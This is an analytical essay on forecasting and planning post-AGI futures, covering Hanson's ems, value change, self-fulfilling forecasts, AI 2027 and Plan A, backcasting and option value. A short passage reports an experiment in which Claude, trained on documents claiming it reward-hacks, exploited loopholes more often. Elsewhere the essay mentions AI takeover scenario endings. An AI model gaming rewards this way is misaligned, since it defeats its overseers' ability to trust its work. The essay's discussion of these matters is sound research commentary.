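In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Bryan Caplan accepts that someone could describe the future role of AI without getting into the philosophy of mind, but he thinks Hanson failed to do so. Caplan argues that if Hanson were really agnostic about whether ems are as human as we are, roughly half the book would be about biological humans. He puts the actual share at "more like 2%".

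Caplan doesn't explain why it should be half, but one way to justify that share is to allocate pages in proportion to years of conscious life. Suppose there are as many ems as humans. If the ems are conscious, they live 500 years for every human year, so humans deserve about 0.2% of the pages. If they aren't, humans deserve all of them. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should then give humans about 50%, while someone who is 98% sure that ems are conscious should give humans about 2%.

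But authors can give a subject space for other reasons. Caplan himself says that humans in Hanson's scenario would contribute nothing to the economy and live off their wealth, so even an economist who thought ems had no inner life would have to write mostly about ems to explain that economy. The page count shows what Hanson found worth explaining, which is deciding in the weak sense, but it's poor evidence that he thinks ems matter morally. This defense is weaker for the passages on love and religion. Caplan calls those passages silly for a different reason, that people would choose robot-like humans to copy. That is also a forecast, and either Caplan or Hanson could be wrong about it.

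Caplan quotes Hanson's forecast that the "vast majority of people will live at the subsistence level". With ten billion rich humans and a trillion poor ems, that is true of 99% of people if ems are people and of nobody if they aren't. Hanson could easily have avoided this ambiguity by writing "the vast majority of ems".

Caplan himself forecasts some values. He expects robot-like ems to leave humans in charge, and human-like ems probably to do terrible things to the humans they live alongside. Even a small risk of conflict in each em generation would add up quickly. If 500 generations of 25 em years each passed in 25 ordinary years, a 1% risk per generation would make the chance of at least one conflict about 99%. This calculation depends heavily on what ems want, but not on whether they have feelings.

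### Values that nobody holds yet

Hanson's ems start with the values of the people scanned to make them, but a forecast for later centuries also has to allow for values changing. The philosopher John Danaher calls the study of how values might change "axiological futurism" (an axiology is a theory of what is good and bad). *Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) explains Danaher's method and proposes changes to it.

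Danaher starts from the ways moral systems differ on what is good, who counts morally, which goods take priority, and how people should distribute them. Each difference becomes a dimension along which a society could move. Equality, for example, might mean equal opportunity or equal outcomes. A society can score high or low on each, which gives four combinations.

The number of combinations is enormous, and most are ridiculous. Danaher's example is a world where the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. He would narrow the range with evidence from psychology, anthropology and history, and with philosophers' lists of goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship.

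Hopster objects to relying on those lists because new values keep emerging. People clearly articulated sustainability as a value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and it doesn't seem to reduce to anything on Danaher's list. Privacy used to be about physical space and is now largely about information. Values also disappear. The English treated birth outside marriage as a grave moral matter until the early twentieth century, but hardly anyone there does now.

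Hopster wants futurists to stick to real possibilities, as far as anyone can identify them. As with the precautionary principle, he asks for some positive evidence, which could be a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. Knee-scratching has neither, so Hopster excludes it, whereas Betz would have classed it as undecided. The possibility that a public stops caring about elections would probably pass Hopster's test, because several European publics lost faith in them between the world wars. He suggests looking for other candidates in the problems a society is about to face, on the theory that moral norms are often responses to the difficulties of living together.

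Hopster treats all this as compatible with a purely descriptive aim. He adds a rule for people who want to use the results, for instance to design a product that won't cause harm when values shift. They should first work out which changes in values would do the most damage, and then check whether those changes are realistic. He borrows the idea from disaster planning, and argues that climate modellers who try to cover the whole credible range pay too little attention to its worst parts. His rule reverses Hanson's order and openly requires ranking changes in values by the damage they would do.

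*Value changes* are harder to rank by risk than floods, because people disagree more about which ones are harmful. An English clergyman in 1900, asked for the most damaging change that might realistically happen, could well have said that people would stop condemning unmarried mothers. His forecast would have been correct, but most of his great-grandchildren would welcome the change. Anyone listing "risky" value changes should therefore state whose values they are using to judge the risk.

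### When competition settles it

Knowing what people want isn't always enough to predict what will happen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is farming. Farmers got more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because no one chose it.

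The same could happen with ems. According to the Future of Life Institute's review, ems will take over only if humans choose the transition. Each person might choose to be copied because a rival's copy would otherwise take their job, even though they would all have preferred a world without copies. Competition could also change what the copies want. Assadi imagines digital minds that come to enjoy work more, or fear failure more, because such minds outcompete the rest. If these minds could later choose the future deliberately, competition would already have changed the values guiding their choice.

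Assadi says that he doesn't define an evolutionary future in normative terms, and such a future could turn out to be good. A future is evolutionary if the world differs lastingly and significantly from what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand, which is a question about their preferences. The word "significantly" leaves room for the weak kind of deciding. A compromise counts as chosen if those actors might have agreed to it, even if it leaves everyone a little unhappy. Competition that somebody set up on purpose, like an election, also counts as chosen.

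He identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future:

- a world government that can ban practices that are profitable but unwanted
- coordination between states that is strong enough to do the same
- a defensive advantage so large that a community can ignore its competitors

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least

(1 − *w*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)

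where *w* is the chance of a world government, *c* the chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and *d* the chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. Someone who puts each at 50% can't go below 12.5%. Getting the floor down to 1% takes about 78% on all three, or near certainty about one. Assadi concludes that dismissing the possibility requires a specific set of highly confident beliefs, which seems right, though the floor depends on that "inevitable". If competition had only a 60% chance of settling things when all three conditions are missing, 12.5% would become 7.5%.

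Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them money. Their rivals haven't taken them over, which might seem to count against Assadi's argument. He answers that technology currently changes too fast for competition to eliminate expensive habits, and that people are rich enough to afford them, though neither condition has to last.

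Assadi's title refers to "humanity," but he would say that humanity had chosen its future if "some group of humans" at one point decided what goals to give AI systems that then ran the world. That group could be a dozen conspirators. The definition is still descriptive, but a reader who takes "humanity chose" as praise will misunderstand it.

### Forecasts that people read

In all these cases, the forecast has no influence on the people in it. But suppose the foundation publishes the analyst's report, including the probability that two great powers will race to automate their armies, and generals in both countries read it. Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, this one can change the outcome it predicts. If the generals respond by arming, the forecast has helped to cause the race, and if they open talks, it has helped to prevent it.

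Two articles from 1954 showed that a public forecast about people can be accurate, and not only by luck, even when people react to it. Herbert Simon wrote one about election predictions, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote the other about forecasting social events such as price changes. Let *p* be the published probability and *R*(*p*) the actual probability once people have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate if *R*(*p*) = *p*. Assume that *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the actual probability jump.

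When the analyst publishes 0%, the gap *R*(*p*) − *p* between the actual probability and the forecast can't be negative, because a probability can't be lower than zero. When she publishes 100%, the gap can't be positive. A continuous gap must therefore equal zero for at least one forecast from 0% to 100%, and that forecast is accurate. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

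For example, suppose *R*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, so that alarming forecasts make the generals more careful. If the analyst publishes 80%, the actual chance of a race falls to 32%, so her forecast is wrong. If she publishes 50%, the actual chance is also 50%.

To find that number, she has to know how the generals will respond, which is another forecast about people. The theorem also doesn't establish whether there is only one accurate forecast. The table shows two ways the generals might respond if they react only to whether the published figure is above 50%.

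| Published chance of a race | Actual chance if alarm makes them arm | Actual chance if alarm makes them talk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

#### Two accurate forecasts

If alarm makes the generals arm, forecasts of 10% and 90% are both accurate, so the analyst can't choose between them on accuracy. Scoring the forecasts doesn't help either. The Brier score, a common method, penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between her forecast and the result, counting a race as 1 and no race as 0. The average penalty is 0.09 for both forecasts.

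The result can be worse than a tie. If an alarming forecast made a race 99% likely instead of 90%, publishing 99% would bring an average penalty of only about 0.01. An analyst who cared only about her score would then publish 99%, even though doing so would all but guarantee a race, because a near-certain race is easier to predict than an uncertain peace.

The analyst needs some reason other than accuracy to choose a single number to publish. She might choose it because she prefers peace, which is the middle kind of deciding, or she could toss a coin or follow her client's instructions. She can't avoid the choice by staying silent, because the generals will believe something anyway. The critic on the foundation's board has a much better case here than with the list of governments.

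She could instead publish the table. "A race is 90% likely if you expect one and 10% likely if you don't" is true and favours neither outcome. But the generals will form some expectation after reading the table, and she may be able to guess which. If she knows that they remember whatever comes last, then choosing the order of the rows also means choosing which outcome to make more likely.

More than one forecast can be accurate even without the sudden jump in the table. If the actual chance rose smoothly from 10% to 90% as the published figure went from 40% to 60%, then 10% and 90% would still be accurate, and so would 50%.

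#### No accurate forecast

If alarm makes the generals talk, any forecast the analyst publishes will be wrong. Publishing 90% makes the chance 10%, and publishing 10% makes it 90%. Her best option by the Brier score is to publish 50%, which will still be off by 40 percentage points. After publishing 90%, she can still correctly forecast a 10% chance, as long as she keeps that second forecast private.

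This doesn't contradict the theorem, because here the response does jump. How often real responses jump depends on who is reading the forecast. Ten thousand voters will each change their behaviour at a slightly different forecast, so their combined response is nearly smooth and the theorem suits elections well. It suits a standoff between two heads of state less well, since one of them might mobilise as soon as the forecast exceeds a particular figure.

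### Whether "possible" escapes

In both columns of the table, the chance of a race stays between 10% and 90%, so "a race is possible" and "a race is avoidable" are true whatever the analyst publishes. Such claims have an advantage over probabilities here, and someone who only wants to say which futures are open will often avoid the problem.

It doesn't always work. If the figures in the first column were 0% and 100%, then "a race is impossible" and "a race is certain" would each become true once she published it, though both outcomes were open before. Claims about real possibility therefore need a date. What is possible on Monday doesn't depend on what she publishes on Tuesday, but the foundation asked what will be possible after AGI, which may be years after people have read her report. Suppose she warns that a president could use an automated army to abolish elections, and parliament responds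 by requiring a human officer in every unit. Her warning was true when she gave it but may be false ten years later.

Claims that something is *impossible* can do more damage. If experts announce that no treaty could stop the race, diplomats may not try to negotiate one. If a treaty would probably have worked had both sides tried, it was feasible and the experts were wrong. But after a decade in which nobody has trained inspectors or built monitoring equipment, the claim might have become true, partly because the experts made it.

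### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, faced these problems when it published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In the story, AI automates AI research while an American company, OpenBrain, tries to stay ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the scenario's writers, mention in a footnote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. They write that they "emphatically are not doing this" and that they hope what they depict does not happen.

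The footnote is about their motives, but a forecast can start a race whatever its writers hope. It also doesn't cover every motive. Someone who wants a forecast to turn out wrong might exaggerate it so that people act in time. There is some evidence that Kokotajlo and Lifland did not do this. They say openly that the scenario shows something like their most likely date for AGI, and that their median dates are later. In a comment on the group's blog, Kokotajlo says that the group's top priority is being correct and that he leaves advocacy to people who are better at it.

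But readers respond to the forecast they think they have read. One reader told Kokotajlo that he had given everyone a year or two before irreversible bad things happen. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable and wrote that his own median had been 2028 and that Lifland's, as he remembered it, was 2030 or 2032. The reader answered that 2027 had become the group's claim to fame. An analyst working out how people will react to her 50% forecast has to allow for many of them reading it as "it will happen".

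The scenario has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", which AI Futures Project's *Our first project* summarises as AI takeover and "utopia (sort of)". In another footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the second ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. Because they had a target in mind, this half of *AI 2027* belongs at least partly with Börjeson and colleagues' normative scenarios, even though it recommends nothing. The presence of two endings doesn't imply that the good one is as likely as the bad one. How good it is also depends on who is judging. Scott Alexander, who helped to write the endings, describes the outcomes as "oligarchy or extinction" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

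#### The reply on self-fulfilling prophecy

Some critics said that AI Futures Project shouldn't publish stories about AI turning on people, because future AI systems will learn from those stories and might imitate them. Developers first train a system to predict huge amounts of text, then train it to behave in particular ways and solve problems. In its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group argues that the later training matters much more. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, learned from plenty of text about murderous robots but mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be.

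The group also discusses an experiment that seems to support the critics. Researchers at Anthropic trained one version of Claude on fake documents that said Claude constantly "reward hacks", or exploits a loophole to get a high score instead of doing the task. They trained another on documents that said it never did this. The first version cheated more, but the tendency dropped steeply after any further training that dealt with behaviour. The researchers had also made the documents far more prominent in training than a few web pages would be among billions. If imitation turned out to be a serious problem, developers could filter the stories out of the training data. The group adds that one more story would be a tiny share of that data.

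This answer is fairly convincing for AI systems, but it doesn't cover governments. They have few leaders, who can't be retrained after reading a frightening story. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and a single story could have a substantial effect on readers like him. The two columns of the table differ in whether such readers become more inclined to race or to slow down, and nobody seems to have measured which happens.

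### A recommendation written as a story

In 2025 the AI Futures Project wrote in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that *AI 2027* had been "a descriptive forecast" and that its next big project would be prescriptive, showing roughly how the American government ought to act. The group would still write it as a scenario, to test the policies. It argued that anyone proposing a policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes things better, asking at each step what happens next and whether every actor is following its incentives.

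When drafting its story, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could outdo the best human programmers. It then noticed that a robust agreement would need ways of checking compliance, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist yet. So it added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story, and changed its own policy priorities to match. The group chose the goal because of its values, but it discovered the need for better technology by working out what the agreement would require.

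The group also admits that scenarios have drawbacks. A scenario follows a single path, and it's awkward to write that "with 38% probability" the government nationalises AGI. Working out a story in detail can make its writers overconfident, and readers may focus on one future when the policy ought to work in several.

AI Futures Project published its prescriptive scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group distinguishes Plan A from its earlier work by calling it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it considers the plan "plausible enough to aim for". According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, the group still regards *AI 2027* as its default expectation.

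The label applies to the plan as a whole, but many of its claims are predictions. Alexander explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals must behave believably. In the story, China accepts the deal because it shares some American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The writers estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country that secretly kept the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

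Plan A can reasonably exempt America from prediction because it is advice to America. A doctor can recommend that a patient stop smoking without predicting that he will. But "America" includes a Congress, several AI companies and about 340 million people, and Plan A is not advice to all of them. One reader complained that it needs politicians to have accepted by 2028 that AI policy is inseparable from rivalry with China, when most of them see the two as separate issues. He also asked why the government never takes over the companies. Both points require predictions about people whom the plan assumes to be wise.

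The recommendation also depends on forecasts. The group describes several alternatives, including Plan S, which would shut down the development of more powerful AI. In a discussion of the plan, one of its writers says that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Alexander says the main reason not to wait much longer than under Plan A is that treaties fall apart. He notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years and that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. Two people whose top priority is avoiding extinction could prefer different plans just because they disagree about how long a treaty would last.

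Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. He can do that without predicting anything. But whether the plan is "plausible enough to aim for" may depend on who believes it is. If Washington and Beijing each think the other will never sign, neither will spend years building the equipment a treaty needs, and the plan will be as hopeless as they thought. Believing that the other might sign could likewise help make a treaty possible.

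## Planning while the goal is unsettled

Plan A chose a goal and then worked out a story that reached it. The foundation's board can't do that yet, because its libertarian and its socialist still disagree about the best form of government. But it has money to spend this year, and it can't tell from a list of possible futures what to fund. The board could adopt a goal provisionally and ask how to reach it. It could ask for the paths to several goals and the cost of each. Or it could try to keep futures available until its members know more about what they want.

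### Working backwards from a goal

Backcasting means choosing a future end-point and working backwards to find out what would have to happen first. It began with energy studies after the oil shocks of the 1970s. According to Wilson's *Integrated Backcasting*, these studies took experts' description of a desirable future and analysed how feasible it was. John Robinson named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982). Geurs and van Wee quote him as saying that it is concerned with how people can attain desirable energy futures, not with which futures are likely.

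Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed backcasting for problems of environment and development 20 to 100 years ahead. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, list his steps, which the analyst could apply to a world federation:

1. Determine the objectives. The board wants to know how countries could stop their automated armies from fighting one another.
2. Specify goals, constraints and targets. By 2080, a federation commands every automated army, and its members still hold elections.
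3. Describe the present system. The analyst records who owns the armies, who makes their chips and which treaties already exist.
4. Specify the exogenous variables, meaning whatever the study takes as given, such as population growth.
5. Build the scenario. A single command in 2080 requires commanders whom every member trusts. That requires decades of joint inspections, and somebody has to start designing the inspectors' equipment by 2040.
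6. Analyse the impacts. If no member could leave the federation by force, she reports this, and may have to go back and change an earlier step.

The main argument for starting at the end is that people who explore forwards from the present can miss futures that only deliberate effort would reach. Mander (2008) describes forward-looking scenarios as extending a number of key drivers. If a country's emissions have been falling by between 0.5% and 2% a year, extending those trends for 50 years gives total cuts of 22% to 64%. A 90% cut would require a fall of about 4.5% a year, so it won't appear in any of these scenarios, even if the country could achieve it by trying. Kishita and colleagues reserve the word "backcasting" for studies of goals that neither current trends nor ordinary planning would reach.

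The same can happen in politics. Suppose a world federation needs ten agreements in a row, and each has a 50% chance if governments carry on as usual. The chance of getting all ten is 1 in 1,024. If an analyst generated a hundred scenarios at random from these chances, there would be less than a 10% chance that any of them included a federation. If governments that wanted a federation could raise the chance of each agreement to 90%, they would have a 35% chance of getting it.

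She could also find the federation by exploring forwards, if she thought to ask what governments could do when they try. But ten yes/no decisions give 1,024 combinations to examine, and starting from the federation leads her straight to the right one. Nielsen (2026) makes the related point in *Which Future?* that there are too many possible technologies for people ever to invent most of them, so it matters which ideas and institutions guide the search. He worries most about cheap technologies that could end humanity, so he wants those institutions to steer people away from some discoveries.

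The usual objection is that Robinson's procedure doesn't specify who chooses the goal in step 2. Since the early 1990s, researchers in the Netherlands, Sweden and Canada have invited citizens and other interested groups to help choose the goal, which makes the choice more legitimate but still leaves it to whoever comes to the workshop. Geurs and van Wee call backcasting "explicitly normative" because it works from a desired end-point. Kishita and colleagues take a broader view that allows for undesirable end-points, and for studies that start from a goal without stating who would prefer it.

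The broader view seems right, because the analyst needs an end-point, but not necessarily one she wants. She could start from the future in which the ruler has a machine army, find that he or she would need sole control of the army's software by a certain date, and tell the board what to prevent.

In practice, a board with one backcast knows about only one future. Its members may forget that other paths could lead to the same future, which is one of Betz's fallacies. They have also fixed their goal before finding out what they will have to do or give up to reach it.

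### Visions without a route

Some people who write about AGI think the main problem is having no goal at all. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, William MacAskill writes that almost no one has a positive vision of what comes after superintelligence. Without one, he thinks, people will get whatever markets and rivalry between states produce. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a forum post, adds that there are far too many futures without a catastrophe for avoiding disaster to be enough of a guide. It sorts the existing visions into five overlapping clusters.

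| Vision | What would happen | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | People become so rich that cooperation pays better than conflict | Nobody gains a decisive advantage first |
| Liberal pluralism | Groups live by their own values, and anyone can leave | Somebody can enforce the right to leave |
| Waypoint futures | People avoid permanent choices while they reflect | Learning is worth more than the delay costs |
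| Cosmic bargains | Powerful AIs leave humanity a share of the universe | The AIs have a reason to keep the deal |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want on reflection | The AI does this without distorting their wishes |

The survey's main criticism is that these visions tend to lack a theory of transition. They describe a stable world but skip the dangerous period before it, when AI is advancing quickly and nobody has settled who will hold power. In Robinson's terms, they cover step 2 but omit most of step 5.

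To strike a cosmic bargain with AIs that could take everything, humanity would need some leverage when it made the deal, such as control over whether to release them. It would also need to know that the AIs would keep their word. But if people could read an AI's mind well enough to check that, they could probably build an AI that shared their goals, and then they wouldn't need to settle for a share. The steps needed to reach the bargain may therefore also let people get something better.

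Different visions can also have steps in common. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, nearly all the visions it surveys would benefit from better tools for reasoning, forecasting and negotiating. A board that couldn't agree on a vision could still fund those tools. This makes the choice less urgent only among the surveyed visions, because someone with a different goal, such as a would-be dictator, might prefer that his subjects never learned to coordinate.

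### A map of several goals

The board could ask for a map of several goals instead of choosing one. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) compares researchers to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. The researchers explore several paths, each with its own goals and means, and report the costs, risks and side effects without recommending a path. Edenhofer had co-chaired the IPCC working group on cutting emissions, which the article describes as already following this approach to some extent.

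A few lines of such a map for the foundation might look like this:

| If the goal is that | One possible path is to | But this would also mean that |
|---|---|---|
| Elections continue in each country | Put a human officer in every automated unit | An army that skips this rule may react faster |
| One federation controls all armies | Build up joint inspections, then merge the commands | No member could leave by force |
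| One party stays in power | Give it sole control of the army's software | Nobody could remove it if it governed badly |

Each line is a conditional claim, so a party official and a dissident could both make use of the last one.

*Cartography of policy paths* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015), an earlier version of the article, rejects two simpler arrangements. In the technocratic model, researchers choose both the goals and the means, and policymakers turn them into law. In the decisionist model, policymakers choose the goals and researchers look for the means. The decisionist model is close to Weber's position, but it lacks a stage at which findings about the means can lead anyone to reconsider the goals.

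#### Changing the goal after seeing the means

A hypothetical example in *Cartography of pathways* shows how that could happen. A government wants to keep warming below 2 °C as cheaply as possible, so it taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy. Much of the new energy comes from burning plants, which at first looks like a cheap way to reach the target. But growing the plants changes how people use land, which releases greenhouse gases and cancels part of the benefit. The fuel crops may also push up food prices, though people breathe cleaner air because they burn less fossil fuel. The government never listed affordable food among its goals, but now it has to, and it might even revise the 2 °C target.

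Edenhofer and Kowarsch take this idea from the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that people should judge their goals and means together, by the practical consequences of the means. Weber had already accepted that science could show people what they would have to give up for a goal. Edenhofer and Kowarsch build this into their procedure and repeat it, because they also want researchers to check what a policy did before the next round of mapping.

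If they are right, the critic on the foundation's board has the order partly backwards. Board members can't sensibly choose a future until they know which ones they could reach and what they would have to give up for each. But the researchers who map these futures need some goals before they begin, because if they cared only about temperature, they would have no reason to check the price of bread.

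Edenhofer and Kowarsch claim that there are no facts without values. They point out that researchers rely on values such as consistency, and that words like "risk" and "development" can carry moral judgements. Their method doesn't need such a strong claim. As Hammersley argued, valuing consistency doesn't commit a researcher to any policy, and whether fuel crops raise food prices doesn't depend on whether anyone objects to higher prices. Edenhofer and Kowarsch themselves leave the final weighing of goals to fair democratic procedures.

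#### Who chooses the goals on the map?

Edenhofer and Kowarsch themselves raise the main objection to the method. Nobody can map every goal, so somebody has to select a few, and the selection could be biased. They quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Even a modest map takes a lot of work. They suggest that the IPCC could compare worlds that are 1.5, 2 and 3.5 °C warmer. With five sets of policies for each world and ten kinds of side effect, there would be 150 questions to research.

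Edenhofer and Kowarsch propose involving policymakers and other affected people in the selection, and including several goals that are politically important and disputed. This should help, but it also gives a say to people with a motive to keep some paths off the map. Edenhofer and Kowarsch acknowledge that many governments presumably don't want their policies critically evaluated, and that some have strongly opposed it. People left out of the selection have no such say, so the self-government of small peoples, which was missing from the analyst's list, could easily be missing from this map too.

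An omission of this kind is easier to repair than a biased recommendation. Supporters of a missing goal can add a line to the map without disputing the others, though they will need money for the research. The mapmakers' choice of goals is therefore a decision in the weak sense. It has consequences, but readers don't have to accept the mapmakers' ranking of those goals.

### The Foresight Institute's two pathways

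The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, published two scenarios called AI Pathways in 2025. In "Tool AI", people try to get many of the benefits of AGI by building powerful systems that assist them but have limited ability to act on their own. In "d/acc", short for decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration, many groups develop technology from the bottom up and favour the kinds that help people defend themselves. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both reports, based on expert interviews and several rounds of feedback.

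The institute says it isn't prescribing a single preferred outcome. It chose these two futures because people often mention them but rarely explore them in detail, whereas AGI, short timelines and centralised control already get plenty of attention. That is a reasonable basis for the choice, and even someone who disliked both futures could have noticed the gap.

But AI Pathways would be a poor guide if the board had nothing else, because it offers no path for someone who wants AGI as soon as possible or wants one government to control it. The interviews probably add to this bias. Vitalik Buterin, who argued for favouring defensive technology in a 2023 essay, contributed to the d/acc scenario. His knowledge makes the scenario more concrete, but a sceptic would also want to hear from somebody who thinks it would fail. The institute partly addressed this by working with the forecasting site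 Metaculus to turn milestones from both scenarios into forecasting questions. It also offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments, so that opponents could dispute the scenarios step by step.

The experts had preferences, even though the institute didn't adopt one. A reader quoted the Tool AI report as finding that nearly every expert interviewed preferred that future, at least for the near term. This surprised him because only one of 39 votes in his own EA Forum survey had gone to banning AI agents. A member of the project's team replied that people seemed to see Tool AI as a temporary solution that preserved "option value", since they could still develop AGI later. The team member thought the answers might have been very different if the question had been about locking in Tool AI forever.

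So some of these experts could favour Tool AI without having decided whether the world should ever have AGI, since they wanted more time to find out.

### Keeping options open

Nick Bostrom gave a general argument for this attitude in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). People may be deeply confused about what is valuable, and may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. If so, he argued, they should protect and improve their ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. They can tell that they will need this ability without knowing which future to aim for.

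MacAskill calls a society in that position a "viatopia". In the Forethought essay, he defines it as a halfway stage from which society is on course for a nearly ideal future, even if nobody can yet describe that future. A utopia, by contrast, is a final destination, and he points out that earlier generations' utopias often look appalling now. He compares viatopia to higher ground, which lost travellers should head for even if they don't know their destination, because they can see more from there.

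He also rejects the opposite approach of solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". During a transition to superintelligence, many huge problems would arrive at once, and people would need a way to set priorities. For example, they might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser first.

MacAskill and Toby Ord had earlier promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good life is. MacAskill now treats this as one version of viatopia. He provisionally suggests that a viatopia might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He models these on the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", which rational people want whatever else they want. He adds conditions that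 would help a society steer, such as keeping a wide variety of futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

Some of these goods are less neutral than they look. Supporters of "de-growth", a political position that Edenhofer and Kowarsch mention, think that economies should shrink to protect the planet, so they might not want material abundance on the list. A ruler who wanted to preserve one religion for a million years might not want better arguments to win. A very low risk of catastrophe is easier to defend, because people with almost any long-term plan need to survive long enough to carry it out.

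### What waiting is worth

Economists can put numbers on the value of keeping options open. Suppose the board's country could join a world federation that no member can leave. The board doesn't know how good joining would be, partly because its members haven't worked out how much national independence matters to them. They think joining is equally likely to be worth +30 or −20, compared with 0 for staying out.

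If the country joins now, the expected value is

½ × 30 + ½ × (−20) = 5

Suppose instead that it waits until the board knows which figure is right, and then joins only if the figure is +30. The expected value is

½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15

Waiting is better by 10, so it is worthwhile if the delay itself loses less than 10. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the underlying point in 1974 about natural land, which people can leave alone now and develop later, but may be unable to restore once they have developed it.

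The board can calculate this without deciding how much independence matters, because it needs only the possible valuations and their probabilities. The more its members doubt their values, the more they gain by waiting. If joining were worth either +110 or −100, the expected value of joining now would still be 5, but waiting would be worth 55.

A spread of valuations still requires more than the weak kind of deciding, because the board has to put its competing views of independence on one scale. Changing −20 to −40 lowers the value of joining now to −5, and the board could then tell without a calculation that it shouldn't join yet. Waiting is still worth 15, because a board that learns the truth never joins in the bad case.

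The calculation also assumes that somebody is unsure. A board member who is certain that joining is worth +30 gains nothing by waiting and loses something through the delay. If half the board is certain of +30 and the other half of −20, nobody expects to learn anything. Staying out might still be a good truce between them, but Bostrom's argument gives neither side a reason to accept it.

#### When learning is unreliable

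Nobody will learn the true value of a world federation with certainty. Let *q* be the probability that the board reaches the right answer by waiting, whichever figure is true. If it joins only when its answer is favourable, the expected value of waiting is

½ × *q* × 30 − ½ × (1 − *q*) × 20 = 25*q* − 10

This is more than 5 only if *q* is above 60%. At 80%, waiting is worth 10, so a delay that loses more than 5 isn't worthwhile.

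The formula is the same if the board learns the truth but hands the decision to somebody who does the opposite. So *q* has to cover bad motives as well as bad reasoning. Keeping options open for future decision-makers makes sense only if they will probably choose well.

#### Bad options stay open too

An option that looks bad on every valuation has no value to people who choose well, and it is dangerous if they might choose badly. Suppose that while the country waits, it also leaves open a permanent tyranny worth −100. A 10% chance that somebody takes that option creates an expected loss of 10, which cancels the whole benefit of waiting. Making such a tyranny impossible, if the country could do it, would be irreversible, but nobody on the board would regret it.

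Keeping as many options open as possible is therefore a bad rule. MacAskill doesn't recommend it, because he wants society to steer away from dystopias and keep the risk of catastrophe very low. A better rule would be to protect the options that might turn out to be good and close the ones that are bad on every view the board takes seriously. This requires some ranking, but less than choosing a best future would. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. Even on disaster the agreement isn't complete, because a would-be tyrant may want a future that others consider disastrous.

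#### Delay can close options

So far, nothing has happened while the board waits except that time passes and its members learn. But a rival power might use the delay to impose a worse federation, worth −20 whatever the board decides about independence. If the chance of that is *x*, waiting is worth

15(1 − *x*) − 20*x* = 15 − 35*x*

The country should then join now if *x* is above about 29%, even if waiting would reveal the truth and had no other downside. Tool AI has the same weakness, because holding back from AGI preserves the choice only if nobody else builds AGI first.

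Delay can also close options for particular people. If faster AI progress would cure a disease, some patients will die during a pause, and they won't benefit from the wiser decision that follows. Someone who favours speed could therefore say that she is keeping options open too. To compare her claim with the case for waiting, the board has to say whose options it means and how much each option is worth.

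The problem is deeper for the long reflection, which is supposed to come before humanity makes any huge, irreversible decisions. But according to the survey of positive visions, reducing the risk of catastrophe to a negligible level would very likely require some of those decisions, for example about world government, settling space and how to use AI. People would then have to make these decisions before the reflection that was meant to guide them.

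Waiting also needs institutions to protect it. MacAskill wants them to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which is close to locking them in. Finnveden and colleagues had already noted that nobody can lock in a commitment never to lock anything in. A country could reduce this paradox by entrenching only a few rules, such as regular elections and freedom of speech, and leaving people free to change everything else. It would still have to decide who could declare the reflection finished, because giving one person that power would keep the country's options open mainly for that person.

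#### Openness as a judgement about the future

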